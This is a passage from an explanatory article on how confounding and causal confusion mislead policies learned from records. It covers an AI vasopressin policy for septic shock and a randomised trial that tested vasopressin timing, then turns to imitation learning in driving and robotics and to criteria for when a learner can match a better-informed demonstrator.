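The formula needs a risk ratio above 1, while OVISS reported an odds ratio below 1. Dividing 1 by 0.81 reverses the comparison, so that it describes the extra odds of death when care differs from the policy. When deaths are common, as they are in septic shock, an odds ratio overstates the ratio of the risks, and taking its square root is a standard approximate correction:

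```
RR  ≈  √(1 ÷ 0.81)                =  1.11
E   =  1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11)      =  1.46
```

The study's figure is 1.46, which means that a hidden factor could account for the entire benefit if it was 46 per cent more common when care differed from the policy and raised the risk of death by 46 per cent. The same calculation gives 1.27 for 0.91, the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect, so a factor of only that strength could make the result statistically insignificant.

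The E-value is a minimum, and a factor of exactly 1.46 is enough only if every patient in one group has it. With more ordinary numbers the factor must be somewhat stronger. Imagine that 32 per cent of patients die after prompt antibiotics and 52 per cent after late ones, and that vasopressin makes no difference at all. If antibiotics come late for 20 per cent of patients whose care matches the policy and 40 per cent of the others, then

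```
Care matches the policy    0.8 × 32 + 0.2 × 52  =  36 deaths per 100
Care differs               0.6 × 32 + 0.4 × 52  =  40 deaths per 100
```

The ratio is again 1.11. The policy would seem to save four lives per 100 patients because the teams that happened to follow it also gave antibiotics sooner.

OVISS had no data on antibiotics, the results of bacterial cultures, the use of other vasopressors, or control of the infection's source, for instance by draining an abscess. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) list these omissions in *ABC’S of AI*, a guide that teaches clinicians to appraise such studies, and conclude that fairly small unrecorded differences could influence the results. The formula also treats agreement with the policy as a single exposure, but the doctors could make a new decision every hour, and small hidden influences can multiply over a series of decisions.

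To create a false benefit, a hidden factor must make agreement with the policy more likely and death less likely. Kalimouttou and colleagues write that it would have to increase both agreement and mortality, but a factor like that would hide a benefit. Attentive care would create a false benefit, and they mention it as a possible reason for the better outcomes. The same would happen if doctors tended to withhold vasopressin from patients they no longer expected to save.

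Confounding by indication, the main suspected problem with the AI Clinician, would instead make vasopressin look harmful. A program trained on such records would be expected to recommend it less often than doctors did, but the vasopressin program recommended it for nearly three times as many patients as doctors gave it to. The records could therefore understate the benefit of vasopressin as well as exaggerate it, and the E-value does not show which is more likely.

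Kalimouttou and colleagues also looked for associations that should not exist. In one test, they checked whether agreement with the policy predicted dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. It did not, but this test would miss the factors that Murray and colleagues list, such as late antibiotics, because they would make death more likely in both odd and even hours. The other test replaced the policy with an arbitrary rule of starting vasopressin two hours after shock began. Following that rule was not significantly associated with mortality (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). This test is more informative because attentive teams might also have followed the arbitrary rule more often, but the interval still allows for a modest bias.

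### A reward for using less norepinephrine

The policy could also be wrong for a reason unrelated to confounding. According to Murray and colleagues, the program lost 20 points when a patient died and gained 1 point when the norepinephrine dose fell. Adding vasopressin usually allows doctors to reduce norepinephrine, because both drugs raise blood pressure. A program with this reward will tend to favour vasopressin whether or not it improves survival.

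The small rewards can add up to more than the large penalty. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the 20-point penalty for a death in hour 120 counts as about 6 points at the start of treatment (20 × 0.99¹²⁰), which is less than the reward for seven early reductions in norepinephrine. A program that made this trade would be pursuing the wrong goal, unlike the program in the invented hospital, which had the right goal but a false belief.

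When Kalimouttou and colleagues gave every part of the reward equal weight, following the policy was no longer significantly associated with survival. Murray and colleagues object that equal weights make mortality count for even less. They recommend the opposite check, making the penalty for a death so large that no sum of small rewards could exceed it.

Another weakness is that the 14 variables describe the patient's condition in the current hour but not how it has been changing. A patient whose blood pressure is falling can look the same as one whose pressure is recovering. Murray and colleagues call this state aliasing, and it resembles the merging of patient states that led Liu and colleagues' program to recommend too little treatment. The association also disappeared when the researchers used two-hour steps. Longer steps lose information about timing, so this doesn't prove that the original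 result was an artefact, but a doctor would want a recommendation to depend less on the length of the time step.

### Hospitals that switched every month

In February 2024, a year before OVISS appeared, the American hospital group Intermountain Health began VASSPR, a trial of vasopressin timing. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes two strategies: starting vasopressin when the dose of norepinephrine or similar drugs reaches 0.1 μg/kg/min, or waiting until it reaches 0.4.

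Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho took part. Each started with a randomly chosen strategy and switched to the other every month. Patients were grouped by the strategy their hospital was using when they first received a vasopressor for septic shock, so their group depended on the date rather than on anything a doctor noticed at the bedside. Late antibiotics, uncontrolled infections and every other hidden factor should therefore have been about equally common in both groups.

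The hospitals built the strategies into their ordering software. Doctors could place an order with the month's threshold already in it, and a nurse would start vasopressin when the patient reached that dose. Doctors could still ignore the threshold. The researchers planned to analyse all patients according to their assigned strategy, whatever treatment they received. This preserves the benefit of randomisation but makes any effect look smaller if many doctors depart from the strategy.

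Peltan and colleagues expected about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in 28-day mortality from 33.0 to 27.6 per cent. The trial ended with 3,959 patients, and the results appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. The news agency Europa Press (2026) reported in *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* that early vasopressin did not improve survival, shorten hospital stays or speed recovery. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with the early strategy, but this did not significantly affect the outcomes that matter most to patients. Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse.

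The protocol lists other possible harms, including heart attacks, disturbed heart rhythm and loss of blood supply to the gut or the extremities. The agency's report gives no figures for these harms and no odds ratio or confidence interval for mortality.

### Whether the trial excludes the projected benefit

With about 1,980 patients in each group and mortality near 33 per cent, the trial's 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in mortality would extend roughly 3 percentage points on either side of the observed difference.

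OVISS would predict a benefit of similar size for such a trial. Peltan and colleagues expected about 70 per cent of patients to reach the lower threshold, and 40 per cent of those to die under the later strategy. If starting early had its full effect, an odds ratio of 0.81, mortality among these patients would fall to 35 per cent. Across all patients in the trial, including the mild cases that neither strategy affects, mortality would fall by about 3.5 percentage points.

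| Observed fall in mortality with early vasopressin | Approximate 95% interval | Would it exclude a fall of 3.5 points? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | −3 to 3 | Yes, narrowly |
| 1 point | −2 to 4 | No |
| 2 points | −1 to 5 | No |

All three results would count as "no significant difference", so the reported finding alone does not rule out the projected benefit. It is still evidence against that benefit, because a trial of this size would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting a true fall of 3.5 points. The chance was lower if many doctors ignored the assigned threshold.

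Earlier trials also make the projection look optimistic. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which vasopressin-type drugs reduced the risk of death by 5 per cent, with an interval from a 13 per cent reduction to a 4 per cent increase. The OVISS odds ratio corresponds to a reduction of about 10 per cent, so better timing would have to save about twice as many lives as the best estimate of the number saved by giving the drug at all.

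### Fixed thresholds and a patient-specific policy

Even a precise finding of no difference would not refute the learned policy, because VASSPR compared two fixed thresholds. The policy would start a quarter of patients at doses below 0.08 μg/kg/min and another quarter above 0.45, so about half of its decisions fall outside the range between the trial's two strategies. If early vasopressin helps some patients and harms others, a fixed threshold could have no effect on average even if a policy that distinguished between the two groups would save lives.

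This defence has limits. The policy differs from ordinary care most obviously in giving vasopressin to far more patients, many of them with milder shock, and the 0.1 threshold does that too. The four variables with the most influence on the policy were the time since shock began, the organ failure score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate. These are general measures of how ill someone is, so tailoring could only help if combining them worked better than a threshold on one of them. VASSPR most directly contradicts Achamallah's broader conclusion that patients do better when vasopressin starts earlier.

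Confounding is a plausible reason for the gap between the two studies, but the trial did not separate it from other possible causes. Merged patient states or a reward that favoured lower norepinephrine doses could have produced a poor policy, and chance could have inflated the OVISS estimate or hidden a small benefit in VASSPR. The studies also measured different outcomes, deaths in hospital in one and deaths within 28 days in the other.

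Hospital records can make timing look even more important than OVISS did. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) covers 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin at 0.25 μg/kg/min and not before. In-hospital mortality was 30.6 per cent when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6 per cent when they did not. After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds ratio for death when doctors departed from the protocol was 2.27 (interval 1.08 to 4.85), which gives an E-value of about 2.4.

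By that measure the small study is more robust than OVISS. But it is hard to believe that timing caused a gap of 22 percentage points when almost 4,000 randomised patients showed no clear difference between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4. In about two thirds of the departures, doctors withheld vasopressin from patients who had reached the dose, and they may have had reasons that also affected survival. de Nadal warns of confounding by indication in this study. Strong confounding can itself produce a high E-value, as with the thresholds for Γ.

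### Testing the policy itself

To test the learned policy, researchers would have to randomise its advice. The Cleveland Clinic has designed a pilot trial that could serve as a model. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes how software in the hospital's electronic records will randomly assign about 300 patients to early or standard vasopressin, with the timing based on their norepinephrine dose. Similar software could calculate the learned policy's recommendation every hour and show it to doctors for a randomly chosen half of the patients.

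A third group with a fixed low threshold would make the result easier to interpret. The policy might do better than ordinary care only because more patients received vasopressin, and comparing the policy with the fixed threshold would show whether tailoring added anything. With mortality near 33 per cent, the trial would need about 5,500 patients in two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of 3.5 percentage points. Detecting a further fall of 2 points from tailoring would take about 17,000.

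Researchers could first run an easier check, using the OVISS records to estimate the effect of the two strategies that VASSPR compared. Kalimouttou and colleagues evaluated some simple rules, but only late ones, such as waiting for a norepinephrine dose above 0.7 μg/kg/min. If their method projected a clear benefit for a threshold of 0.1 over 0.4, the records or the method would probably be at fault, and the learned policy's score would be equally suspect. If it projected no difference, as the trial found, it would be more credible that the policy gains something by treating patients individually, though that claim would still be untested.

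## The brake light: copying a driver and mistaking effect for cause

The clone in the invented hospital did worse than the doctors because its files left out how ill each patient was. A clone can also fail because its input contains too much. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a neural network that learns to drive by behavioural cloning, predicting a human driver's action from a camera image. The image shows the road ahead and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver presses the brake. In the recordings the light and the braking go together, so the network can predict braking well from the light. When the network drives by itself, the light stays off until the network brakes, so a network that relies on the light doesn't start braking.

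If engineers cover the dashboard, the same network has to respond to pedestrians instead, and it drives well. De Haan and colleagues call the failure causal misidentification, because the cloned policy has mistaken the causes of the expert's actions. Most later work uses the name in their paper's title, causal confusion. Its telltale symptom is that extra information makes the policy worse. The brake light is only an illustration, but the same symptom appeared in their experiments and in earlier work on driving.

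### Why copying the last action scores so well

Training favours the light because the driver's action rarely changes from one moment to the next. Suppose a recording contains 1,000 moments, during which the driver brakes for ten hazards. The driver presses the brake ten times, releases it ten times, and repeats the previous action at the other 980 moments. A policy that repeats the previous action, which it can read from the light, is right 98 per cent of the time. A policy that bases its actions on the road and is wrong at 40 moments is right 96 per cent of the time.

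The copying policy makes its 20 mistakes at exactly the moments when the driver responded to something. If it starts without braking, it never brakes, and it hits all ten obstacles. If it ever brakes by accident, it never releases the brake. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also calls this the latching problem, because the imitator latches on to its own history.

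### What confounds what

In the medical cases, the action was the supposed cause and the patient's survival the result. The diagram that de Haan and colleagues draw has different roles. The supposed causes are the parts of the current observation, and the result is the expert's next action:

```
                          →  pedestrian in view  →  driver brakes
previous state and action
                          →  brake light on
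```

The previous state and action influence everything in the current observation. A pedestrian who was in the road a moment ago is probably still there, and a driver who braked a moment ago has turned on the brake light. The light is therefore associated with braking but doesn't cause it. De Haan and colleagues call the previous state and action a confounder, and the light a nuisance variable.

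An intervention would separate the two. If someone switched the light on by hand, the driver would ignore it. P(brake | do(light on)) is therefore the ordinary rate of braking, while P(brake | light on) is close to 1. de Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner can predict the expert's response to every intervention on the observation only if it has found the true causes.

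Statistical tests on the recordings may fail to identify the true causes of the expert's actions. In MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input carried about the expert's action. The two true causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits, and the previous action, a nuisance variable, carried 0.65. After they accounted for the previous state and action, all three figures fell below 0.03, because those two almost completely determine the current state. A common test for causes would therefore have rejected the true ones as well.

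### More input, lower reward

de Haan and colleagues tested the effect in MountainCar, the hopping robot Hopper, and three Atari games: Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each, they trained two networks of the same design on the same demonstrations. One received the usual observation and the other also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number or as a small digit in the corner of the screen. In MountainCar and Hopper, random noise took the place of the extra number for the first network, so both had inputs of the same size.

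Both networks had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, and in Pong the network given the previous action had the lower error. But when the networks chose the actions, those given the previous action collected less reward. They either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never caught up.

De Haan and colleagues pointed to a more realistic case in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). The experiment used the video game Grand Theft Auto V, whose navigation system served as the expert and supplied 2.5 million frames. The networks received the view from a dashboard camera and an overhead sketch of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions, the sketch also included the car's past positions or a road map. Wang and colleagues tested each network ten times at eight new locations, and the game's autopilot took over whenever the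 car got stuck.

| Overhead sketch | Extra input | Perplexity | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel up | None | 0.989 | 269 | 3.38 |
| Direction of travel up | Past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 6.49 |
| Direction of travel up | Road map | 1.010 | 219 | 4.12 |
| North up | None | 0.969 | 236 | 2.46 |
| North up | Past positions | 0.853 | 97 | 6.60 |
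| North up | Road map | 0.975 | 214 | 3.46 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a network predicts the expert's actions on held-out recordings, so lower is better. Wang and colleagues define it as a negative logarithm. If the logarithm is natural, a network scoring 0.989 typically gave the expert's actual choice a probability of 37 per cent, and one scoring 0.834 gave it 43 per cent.

The two networks with past positions predicted the expert's driving best but drove worst. A developer who chose a network by its offline score would have picked one with nearly twice as many collisions as the same network without history. The problem showed up in test drives in the game but not in the held-out recordings, because the expert drove in all of those recordings and the past positions were always those of a competent driver.

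The number of collisions varied greatly between runs (the 6.49 figure has a standard deviation of 5.72), but the pattern is the same for both orientations of the sketch. Adding the road map also made the driving worse, though the map contains no trace of past actions, so extra input can do harm for other reasons. With the map, however, perplexity got slightly worse too, so the offline score at least worsened along with the driving.

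### Searching for the true causes

If an observation has n parts, each may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, which gives 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. Training a separate policy for each set is impossible when n is large, so de Haan and colleagues train one network to play the part of all of them. For every training example they draw a random string G of n zeros and ones, blank out the inputs marked 0, and give the network both the remaining inputs and the string itself. Training minimises

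average over G of loss( f(X ⊙ G, G), A )

where X is the observation, A is the expert's action, f is the network, and X ⊙ G is the observation with the blanked inputs set to zero. The result is a graph-parameterised policy. Anyone who wants the policy that ignores the brake light can set the light's digit in G to 0.

The next step, targeted intervention, finds out which G is right. In one version, the researchers run a mixture of all the policies, collect the situations it reaches, and ask the expert what to do in those where the policies disagree most. In the driving example with two inputs, two questions would be enough:

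| Inputs the policy uses | Light on, road clear | Light off, pedestrian ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Light only | Brakes | Drives on |
| Road only | Drives on | Brakes |
| Both | Unclear | Unclear |
| Neither | Same in both | Same in both |
| **Driver's answer** | **Drive on** | **Brake** |

The other version needs no expert. The algorithm picks a G, runs the corresponding policy for a whole episode, and records the total reward. To avoid trying all 2ⁿ values of G (about a billion for 30 inputs), it uses linear regression to fit one weight per input. Inputs that tend to raise the reward get high weights. The algorithm then favours values of G that include those inputs, and finally keeps the most probable one. This version requires a reward, which imitation learners usually lack, and it lets bad policies act, so for a car it has to be run in a simulator.

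In MountainCar and Hopper, both versions found the true causes. The version that used trial runs restored most of the lost reward within tens of episodes. The version that queried the expert restored only part of it, but still outperformed DAgger with the same number of queries. DAgger is the standard remedy for imitators that stray from the expert's behavior. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for the situations it reached, and these answers are added to the training data before the process repeats. DAgger needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar, and tens of thousands in Hopper, to reach a similar reward.

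The Atari results were more mixed. A screen has no natural list of inputs, so de Haan and colleagues first trained another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered the reward somewhat. After trial runs, the network with the extra digit matched the ordinary one in Pong and UpNDown, and improved in Enduro. Querying the expert did not help in any of the three games, perhaps because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward.

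The method also depends on each input describing either a cause or a nuisance variable. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's inputs together, the reward after 20 questions to the expert fell from −140 to −165. They tested the method only in simple settings with an artificial nuisance variable, and left realistic driving for later work.

### Confounding or feedback

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) dispute the diagnosis in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. A confounder biases the link between an observation and the expert's action only if P(action | observation) differs from P(action | do(observation)). In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the learner's input included everything that determined the expert's action, so these probabilities are equal. With unlimited demonstrations that cover every situation, and a network able to represent the expert's policy, a policy trained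 by plain cloning would learn to ignore the brake light.

Some researchers blame feedback instead. The learner's last action becomes part of its next input, so one mistake makes the next more likely, and the learner drifts into situations that the expert rarely or never demonstrated. This is covariate shift, a form of distribution shift in which the inputs change but the right response to each input stays the same. If a learner errs on a fraction ε of the expert's situations, its total number of errors over T decisions can grow in proportion to T²ε, compared with Tε for a learner that can recover. With 1,000 decisions and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the first learner could make 1,000 errors and the second only one.

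Spencer and colleagues are right that there is no unobserved confounder here, by the definition used for the hospital. The driver's previous action and the pedestrian are both recorded, and the light misleads only a network that doesn't use its view of the road properly. But their argument covers only situations that occur in the demonstrations. These may contain many moments with the light on and a pedestrian ahead, a few with the light on and the road just clear, and none in which a car has been braking on an empty road for a minute. A learner has to extrapolate to that last situation, and knowing that the light doesn't cause braking can help it do so, even if confounding isn't the source of the problem.

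The two diagnoses lead to different remedies:

| Remedy | When its supporters recommend it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Find the true causes and ignore other inputs (de Haan and colleagues) | Extra input makes the policy worse | A few expert answers or trial runs, and inputs that separate causes from nuisance variables |
| More demonstrations and a larger network (Spencer and colleagues) | The network can represent the expert's policy exactly | Enough data |
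| ALICE, which gives more weight to demonstrations of situations the learner often reaches (Spencer and colleagues) | The network can't copy the expert exactly, but the expert sometimes visited every situation the learner reaches | An accurate simulator |
| DAgger (Spencer and colleagues) | The learner reaches situations the expert never visited | An expert on call |

To support their view, Spencer and colleagues trained clones with and without the previous action on standard control tasks, using 25 demonstrations for each:

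| Task | Expert | Clone | Clone with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |

Including the previous action as an input did little harm in MountainCar, where de Haan and colleagues had found a clear loss. In Walker2d it reduced the average reward by about 17 per cent, though results varied widely. Spencer and colleagues also report reasonable results from repeating some of the earlier experiments with better optimisation and different networks. They conclude that the usual benchmarks are too easy to produce the compounding errors of real driving. For the same reason, their experiments could not show whether ALICE improves on cloning.

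Some of de Haan and colleagues' own results fit the feedback explanation. They tried generative adversarial imitation learning, in which the imitator practises in the environment until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. In Hopper, the imitator did about equally well with and without the previous action as an input. A learner that experiences the results of its own actions during training apparently doesn't rely on the shortcut, though this one needed about 1,500 episodes of practice.

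Both sides agree that cloning can fail even with unlimited data if the expert reacts to something the learner cannot observe. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) presents the brake light as such a case, with the road hazard as a hidden factor that makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. That reading fits a camera that can't see the hazard, but not the original example, where the pedestrian is in plain view.

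### Robots with longer memories

Many robot designers avoided the problem by giving their policies almost no memory. A robot with so little memory can't count the spoonfuls of sugar it has put in a cup, so researchers have recently gone back to giving policies longer histories. The results depend on the kind of policy and the amount of data.

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured copying directly. They trained a small network to predict each action from the one before, then divided its error on the expert's runs by its error on the policy's own runs. A ratio above 1 means the policy repeats itself more than the expert does. Older policies, which predict actions by regression, had ratios above 1. Diffusion policies, a newer type that produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, had ratios far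 below 1, so they made too little use of their past actions. Torne and colleagues trained them to reproduce past actions as well as predict future ones, and success rates with long histories roughly tripled. This approach is almost the opposite of hiding the brake light.

On real robots, a long history can still be useless or harmful. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on four tasks that need memory, such as searching drawers for a key without opening the same one twice. Diffusion policies with a plain history succeeded in 12.8 per cent of trials on average, compared with 14.4 per cent for policies that saw only the present. One robot with a history made the motions of dropping marshmallows into a bowl with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration. Torne and colleagues' remedy raised the average success rate to 31.8 per cent but never succeeded in the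 drawer search.

Sobol Mark and colleagues also reproduced the misleading offline score under controlled conditions. A simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit code, which required tracking how many buttons it had already pressed. They added a training signal that taught the network to predict that number. The network's predictions improved on held-out demonstrations, but on its own runs their accuracy fell from 86 to 18 per cent, and its success rate fell from 56 to 19 per cent. The added signal did not help because the network learned to infer the number from cues that held only in the expert's runs.

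They attribute the failures to poor coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and demonstrations contain only a few of them. Their method, BPP, shortens the history to a few key images, such as the moment a drawer opens. A vision-language model (a network trained on images and text) picks out these images. BPP succeeded in 53.6 per cent of trials. When they collected more demonstrations for one task, swapping mugs, a policy using the plain history eventually did as well as BPP.

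Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*. They trained almost 200 policies and found that long histories usually work if the network has a suitable design and enough demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations and a history of 92 steps, their robot did well on a version of the marshmallow task, at which Sobol Mark and colleagues' policy with a plain history had succeeded only a quarter of the time. The two groups used different robots, which may explain part of the gap.

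When Agarwal and colleagues halved the usual number of demonstrations, the earlier problem returned in some tasks. In one, longer histories lowered both the error on held-out demonstrations and the success rate, although this comparison rests on a single training run for each policy. Another task required pushing a block to the centre of a table and then back to its starting position. The long-memory policies usually retained that position but failed at the pushing.

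These results favour Spencer and colleagues' diagnosis for this kind of robot. More demonstrations of the same kind largely removed the error, which they would not have done if a hidden factor were responsible, as in the hospital example. When a task has few demonstrations, however, the worse policy can still get the better offline score.

### Corrections and shortcuts in large models

A related fault appears when a small network learns to correct a large one. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) left a large robot model, π0.5, unchanged and trained a correction module on data from when a human operator took over. The module learned to predict the operator's action minus the model's action. On a simulated task of placing a soft pad, π0.5 alone succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time. Adding a correction module that did not receive the model's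 action as input raised the success rate to 95 per cent. When the module did receive that action, the success rate was only 40 per cent, and the gripper often hovered over the target until time ran out.

Guo and colleagues call this causal confusion. They prove that a module that receives the model's action as an input can cancel that action exactly, so its task becomes cloning the operator from scratch. A small network with a few hours of corrections does this badly. The proof shows that the two tasks are equivalent, but not that the module mistakes an effect for a cause, so the problem could equally be too little data for a hard task. Guo and colleagues take no side on whether to call it causal confusion or covariate shift, and consider it "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

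In self-driving research, the modern counterpart of the brake light is the car's "ego status", meaning its own speed and other measurements of its motion. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), a study of driving systems built on vision-language models, notes that a system can achieve competitive driving results from ego status and navigation instructions alone, without visual input, and describes such shortcuts as an open challenge. A test that a system can pass this way reveals little about whether other systems use visual information about the road.

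Current remedies draw on both diagnoses. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists several, including one system that randomly hides the car's past motion during training and another that practises in a reconstructed 3D scene, where it experiences the results of its own driving. De Haan and colleagues had also tested random hiding, which helped in MountainCar and Hopper but less than their search for the true causes. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) instead changes the network's design so that one part reasons about the scene separately from the car's own motion. It reports less reliance on the shortcut and leading results on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. Those results are "open-loop", meaning the system's plans never move the car, so they can't show whether it would recover from its own mistakes.

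## Copying a driver who sees what the learner cannot

Drones filming a motorway from above can record each car's speed and position, but not its tail lights. Drivers watch the tail lights of the car in front, so a program that learns from this footage lacks information they acted on. The tail light is an unobserved confounder, unlike the earlier brake light, which was an extra input that misled the learner. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) use this example to work out when a learner can match a demonstrator who knew more.

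### A perfect copy with half the score

In their model, every quantity is 0 or 1. Z stands for the recorded speeds and positions, L for the tail light, X for the driver's acceleration and Y for the reward. The footage shows neither L nor Y. The expression a ⊕ b ("exclusive or") is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they are equal, and ¬ turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1.

```
   tail light     L  ←  Z ⊕ U
   driver         X  ←  Z ⊕ ¬L
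   reward         Y  ←  X ⊕ Z ⊕ L
```

Z and U are independent tosses of a fair coin. The first line makes the tail light depend partly on the traffic and partly on a hidden factor U, which could be the front driver's intentions. By the second line, the driver accelerates (X = 1) if Z and L are equal and holds back (X = 0) if they differ. The third line rewards exactly that choice:

| Z | U | L | Driver's action X | Driver's reward Y | Reward for the other action |
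|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The driver scores 1 in every row. The learner has only the columns for Z and X, in which the driver accelerates half the time whether Z is 0 or 1. A clone of this behaviour therefore chooses between the two actions with equal probability, is right half the time, and has an expected reward of 0.5. It already reproduces the recorded behaviour perfectly, so more footage or a larger network would not help. No other policy based on Z does better, because the right action is always the opposite of U, and Z contains no information about U.

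The model is a worst case because, on a real motorway, the front car's speed soon shows that it is braking, so a clone with the drone's data would tend to react late rather than at random. In the invented hospital, the clone lost only 0.03 from lacking data on how ill each patient was.

### Matching a score that nobody can measure

Because the footage doesn't show the reward, the learner can't calculate how good any policy is. Imitation needs less than that. If the driver is good, a policy that does as well as the driver is good too, even if nobody knows the score. Zhang and colleagues call the driver's performance imitable if the data determine a policy π, using only the learner's inputs, for which

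P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

in every model that fits the causal diagram. The left side is the distribution of rewards when the learner drives, and the right side is the distribution when the human does.

Imitability and identifiability are different properties, and neither implies the other. Suppose a driver's action X affects the reward Y only through an intermediate result W, and no hidden factor is involved. If nobody records Y, nobody can determine from the data what reward a policy would get, so the policy's value is not identifiable. But a learner that chooses each action as often as the driver did will perform as well as the driver, so the driver's performance is imitable.

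In a second example, someone does record Y, but a hidden coin toss U affects both the action and the reward:

```
   X  ←  U          W  ←  X          Y  ←  U ⊕ ¬W
```

The driver always scores 1, while a learner that cannot see U scores 0.5 whatever it does. An analyst could calculate the learner's score from the recordings by following the action's effect through W, a technique called front-door adjustment. The value of every policy available to the learner is therefore identifiable, even though none of them matches the driver.

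### The π-backdoor criterion

Zhang and colleagues give a test for imitability that uses only the causal diagram. It looks for a set of recorded variables **Z** that the learner can use as inputs and that satisfies

(Y ⊥ X | **Z**) in the diagram without the arrows that leave X

where ⊥ means "is independent of". In words, once **Z** is known, the driver's action and the reward must have no connection except the action's own effect. If such a set exists, the learner can match the driver by cloning P(x | **z**), the driver's choices given those variables. The highway diagram has these arrows:

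```
   speeds and positions (Z)   →  tail light, acceleration, reward
   tail light (L)             →  acceleration, reward
   acceleration (X)           →  reward
```

Deleting the last arrow leaves two paths between acceleration and reward. The learner can account for the one through Z. The other runs from acceleration back to the tail light and on to the reward, and it stays open because nobody recorded the tail light. No set of inputs passes the test, so the driver's performance is not imitable.

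Now remove the arrow from the tail light to the reward. This could describe a faulty light that flickers for no reason, although the driver still reacts to it. The set {Z} then passes. Since the reward depends only on the action and Z, the clone's expected reward is

E[Y | do(π)] = Σ P(z) · P(x | z) · E[Y | x, z] = E[Y]

The clone varies its speed at random, but so, in effect, did the driver.

The criterion is necessary and sufficient. If a set of variables passes, cloning on that set will match the driver, whatever formulas the arrows represent. If no set passes, no algorithm can guarantee a match from the diagram and recordings of this kind, however many there are. In that case, an engineer can add a sensor instead of continuing to adjust the network.

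A negative answer means that imitation can't be guaranteed to work in every model with the same diagram, but the data may rule out the models where it fails. In a noisier version of the example with W, the driver scores 0.82 and a plain clone would score about 0.70. Front-door adjustment shows that always choosing X = 0 would match the driver's 0.82. Zhang and colleagues call such cases practically imitable. To find them, the learner needs a record of the reward, or of a stand-in that carries all of the action's effect on the reward.

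### When an extra input does harm

The criterion can also exclude inputs that look useful. Zhang and colleagues tested this on drone recordings that they modified to fit a chosen diagram. In the diagram, a car in the left lane brakes in response to the same tail light and to the weather, and the weather also affects the reward. The human driver ignores this car. A clone that uses the left car's braking as a clue to the tail light makes its own speed depend on the weather, although the human driver's speed does not.

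They measured the gap between the driver's and the clone's reward distributions by adding up the absolute differences in probability. The gap was 0.0018 for a clone that used only the front car's speed and 0.2937 for one that also used the left car. In a second test, with images of handwritten digits as the intermediate result, the gap was 0.0634 for their method and 0.1900 for plain cloning. Both tests assume that the diagram is correct, which the researchers could guarantee because they built the data to match it.

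In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) extend the theory to sequences of decisions. They also show that a learner can match a driver even when it lacks one of the driver's senses. In one example, a human driver reacts to car horns, but the learner has no microphone. If its cameras cover the front, back and side, the learner can work out from the traffic when a horn would sound, and it matches the driver's score of 1. Without the side camera, it scores 0.5.

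When a task involves several decisions, checking separately whether a learner can imitate each one can give the wrong answer. Suppose a driver's first action depends on a coin toss the learner cannot see, and the same toss influences a signal that guides the second action. The two influences can cancel out in the reward, so the driver always scores 1. A learner can copy the response to the signal exactly, but it has to guess the first action, so the influences no longer reliably cancel and it scores 0.5 on average. Conversely, a well-chosen second action can make an unavoidable mistake in the first irrelevant to the reward.

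The extended criterion therefore works backwards from the last decision. Each step assumes that the learner makes all the later decisions. Either some recorded variables must then pass the earlier test, or the current action must no longer affect the reward. This version is also necessary and sufficient, and a fast algorithm finds suitable inputs if they exist.

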